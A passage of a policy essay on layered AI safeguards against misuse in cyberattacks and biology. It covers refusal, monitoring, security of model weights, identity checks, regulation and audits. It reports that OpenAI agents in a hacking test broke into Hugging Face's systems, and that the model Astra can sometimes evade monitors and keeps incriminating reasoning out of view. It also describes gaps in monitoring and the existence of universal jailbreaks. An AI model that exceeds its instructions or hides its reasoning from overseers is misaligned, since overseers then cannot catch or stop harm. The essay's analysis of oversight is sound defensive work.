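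A thief who copies a company's weights is in the same position as the user of an open-weight model. METR's developer must therefore have strong security, meant to stop most malicious attackers, before it develops a model at the dangerous level. That standard presumably doesn't cover attacks by the most capable states. For Astra, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, restricts what its computers can send out and runs a programme to detect disloyal staff.

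Refusal also protects less inside the company developing a model, where researchers train and test models, sometimes deliberately without refusals. OpenAI now monitors every internal use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also requires a safety evaluation and a period of restricted use before wide internal release of Astra models.

Refusing harmful requests also doesn't help when nobody has made one. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The main protections against this kind of incident are a model that stays within its instructions and a monitor that detects when it doesn't. OpenAI reports progress on keeping models within their instructions but a setback in monitoring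 them. It says Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

### Does refusal only buy time?

Refusal on a hosted model only delays misuse, because open-weight models eventually catch up. In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the delay at four to eight months. That estimate is almost a year old and the gap may differ between subjects, but the conclusion holds for any figure of this size.

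How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders repair software flaws in the meantime. Suppose they find and repair half of the remaining serious flaws every three months. After four months, 40% of the flaws are left, and after eight months, 16%. If defenders take a year to repair half, 79% are left after four months and 63% after eight. Attackers who finally get the ability find far fewer targets if repairs are fast, but if repairs are slow, refusal has mostly postponed the damage.

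The delay also recurs each time a company releases a better model with safeguards that hold. Attackers who depend on open weights fall behind again, and defenders with early access to the new model can prepare before those attackers catch up. This is a good reason for refusal in cybersecurity, where repairs can take days, but a weaker one in biology, where a few months is a short time to develop a vaccine or stockpile equipment.

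When the safeguards fail, the delay shrinks. A month of failure uses up a quarter of a four-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month lead. The loss may be greater if attackers save what they get, such as a list of unknown flaws, and use it later.

The argument that refusal gives society time to prepare is a sound defence of a release only if the developer or a government can show what work is being done in that time. A policy that funds filters but not repairs, screening or public health leaves the time unused.

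### What the other layers can do

Monitoring shortens t in the formula. When an account passes certain risk levels, OpenAI reviews it and may add monitoring, make the model refuse more, cut off advanced abilities or close the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI concedes that acting on accounts is a coarse tool and that its automated systems may flag useful defensive work.

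Monitoring also has gaps that vary by product. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, so harm can happen before the monitor intervenes. On one of OpenAI's APIs, some requests carry nothing that links them into a conversation. The monitor can check each of these requests and raise an alert, but it can't analyse them as one sequence or pause the task. A developer that claims to monitor "all" use should say what the monitor can do in each product.

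Repairing software protects people even from attackers whom no company has noticed, but it has to be quick. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser without advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers. An organisation that installs updates once a month could remain exposed for most of a month, even if the repairs were ready on the second day.

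Some evidence suggests that good defences still stop Astra. The security company Irregular gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its successful attacks was on a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results on the browser and the operating system, unless the two organisations mean different things by "hardened", which they may well do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that companies have not agreed on best practice in security.

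Incident reporting can help protect later victims, though it comes too late for the first. If a company reports that a technique has defeated its filters, other companies can test for it, and a government can warn likely targets. Reports are especially useful when layers of safeguards share weaknesses, because one company's failure is then evidence that other companies' safeguards may fail too.

### What the rules demand, and who checks

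Most rules for advanced models call for developers to manage risk but don't specify how well a safeguard must work. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, requires developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The law doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026).

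A model's safety score can depend greatly on whether it reflects the model's average or worst answers. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from public safety tests, varying each item's wording or framing and also placing it in a simulated agent task. Scores based on a model's worst answer to each item were 14 to 37 points lower than scores based on its average across these versions.

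Part of this drop would occur even if no version were especially hard. A model that answers safely 80% of the time will give safe answers to all five versions of an item only 33% of the time (0.8^5), if its answers are independent. The lower figure still matters because an attacker can also try five versions. A company that reports only the average may meet a legal duty to test while leaving out the figure most relevant to misuse.

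The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. METR based its example framework mainly on the code's chapter on safety and security, though the particular risk levels and safeguards are METR's suggestions and not legal requirements. The example shows how little a policy of this kind has to rest on refusal:

| Safeguard | Cyberattack | Chemical and biological weapons |
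|---|---|---|
| Security against theft | Before development | Before development |
| Identity checks | For advanced abilities | For advanced abilities |
| Monitoring and bans | Required | Required |
| Refusal and filters | Best effort | Must withstand dedicated red teaming |
| Universal jailbreaks | No set test | None found in thousands of hours |

METR's lower standard for refusal in cyberattack makes sense, because attackers and defenders ask for the same things and experts keep finding universal jailbreaks. Companies therefore have to rely more on identity checks and monitoring. But if a company enforces the identity check only with a filter on a public model, the check is no stronger than the filter. METR's example avoids this by sending unverified users' requests to a weaker model, which works only if the system recognises which requests to send.

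In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse through which government agencies handle software vulnerabilities. Because the clearinghouse supports the repair of vulnerabilities, it would still be useful if refusal failed. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. These promises cover only one company, and Anthropic itself wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

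California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed later that year, requires reports within 72 hours. Such laws make it harder for developers to ignore their published policies, but they don't set a minimum resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer with a weak policy can comply by following it.

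Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a voluntary policy that covers cyberattack, but the policies vary in what they count as dangerous. The Forum finds that nearly all of them focus on how much a model helps people, usually those with little skill, and that they generally don't set thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups. Refusal works best against unskilled attackers, so a policy that relies on refusal and has no such threshold overlooks the state groups most able to get round it. Meta's policy differs usefully in that one of its thresholds depends on defenders. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them, so faster repairs would make the same model less dangerous under the policy.

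A company can also change a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

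Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check such decisions. They point out that leading AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than makers of consumer products or companies that publish financial accounts. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models, because even an unreleased model can cause harm. The auditors could apply the failed-layer test by asking to see the logs, the procedure for withdrawing a model and the results of attacks on several layers at once.

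Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The next level requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods for this. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, to protect their independence.

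### The case against heavier duties

Additional layers have drawbacks even when they work. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Monitoring means companies keep and examine more of their customers' conversations. Identity checks exclude people who can't prove who they are or have good reasons not to. Heavier duties would burden millions of honest users in these ways to hinder a small number of attackers.

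Rules for careful companies can also push attackers to other models. If one country requires strict safeguards but a comparable model is available from another country or as a free download, the rules may inconvenience local defenders more than foreign criminals. This is a strong objection to demanding ever stronger filters on a model that has open-weight rivals. Similar reasoning applies to security in METR's example, where a developer need not protect the weights of a model less capable than one already free to download. The objection is much weaker against support for software repairs and DNA screening, which protect people whichever model an attacker uses.

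Lawmakers may also choose the wrong requirements. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber abilities considered advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice, and that companies don't agree on what "significant" help to an attacker means. A law that required a high score on a fixed set of jailbreaks would soon reward developers for stopping outdated attacks. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, acknowledge that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and that there are too few qualified auditors. Officials can also act on incomplete evidence, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed.

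These objections are good reasons to match duties to the damage a failure could do. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a model's refusals fail for a month, and that better monitoring would prevent 70% of the resulting damage. For a model that could contribute to $1 billion of damage in that month, monitoring prevents an average of $70 million of damage a year (0.1 × 0.7 × $1 billion). For a model that could contribute to $50 million, it prevents $3.5 million. If monitoring costs $20 million a year, a law should require it only for the more dangerous model.

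The numbers are invented, and a real regulator would struggle to estimate them. But the regulator wouldn't have to choose a technology or a set of jailbreaks to use this calculation. The developer would have to show how much damage a failed month could do and which of its measures would reduce it, and it could propose cheaper measures if they worked as well. A small company with a weak model could do this in a page. A company that wanted to sell a model rated Critical would need evidence for each layer, including tests of whether the same attack defeats several of them.
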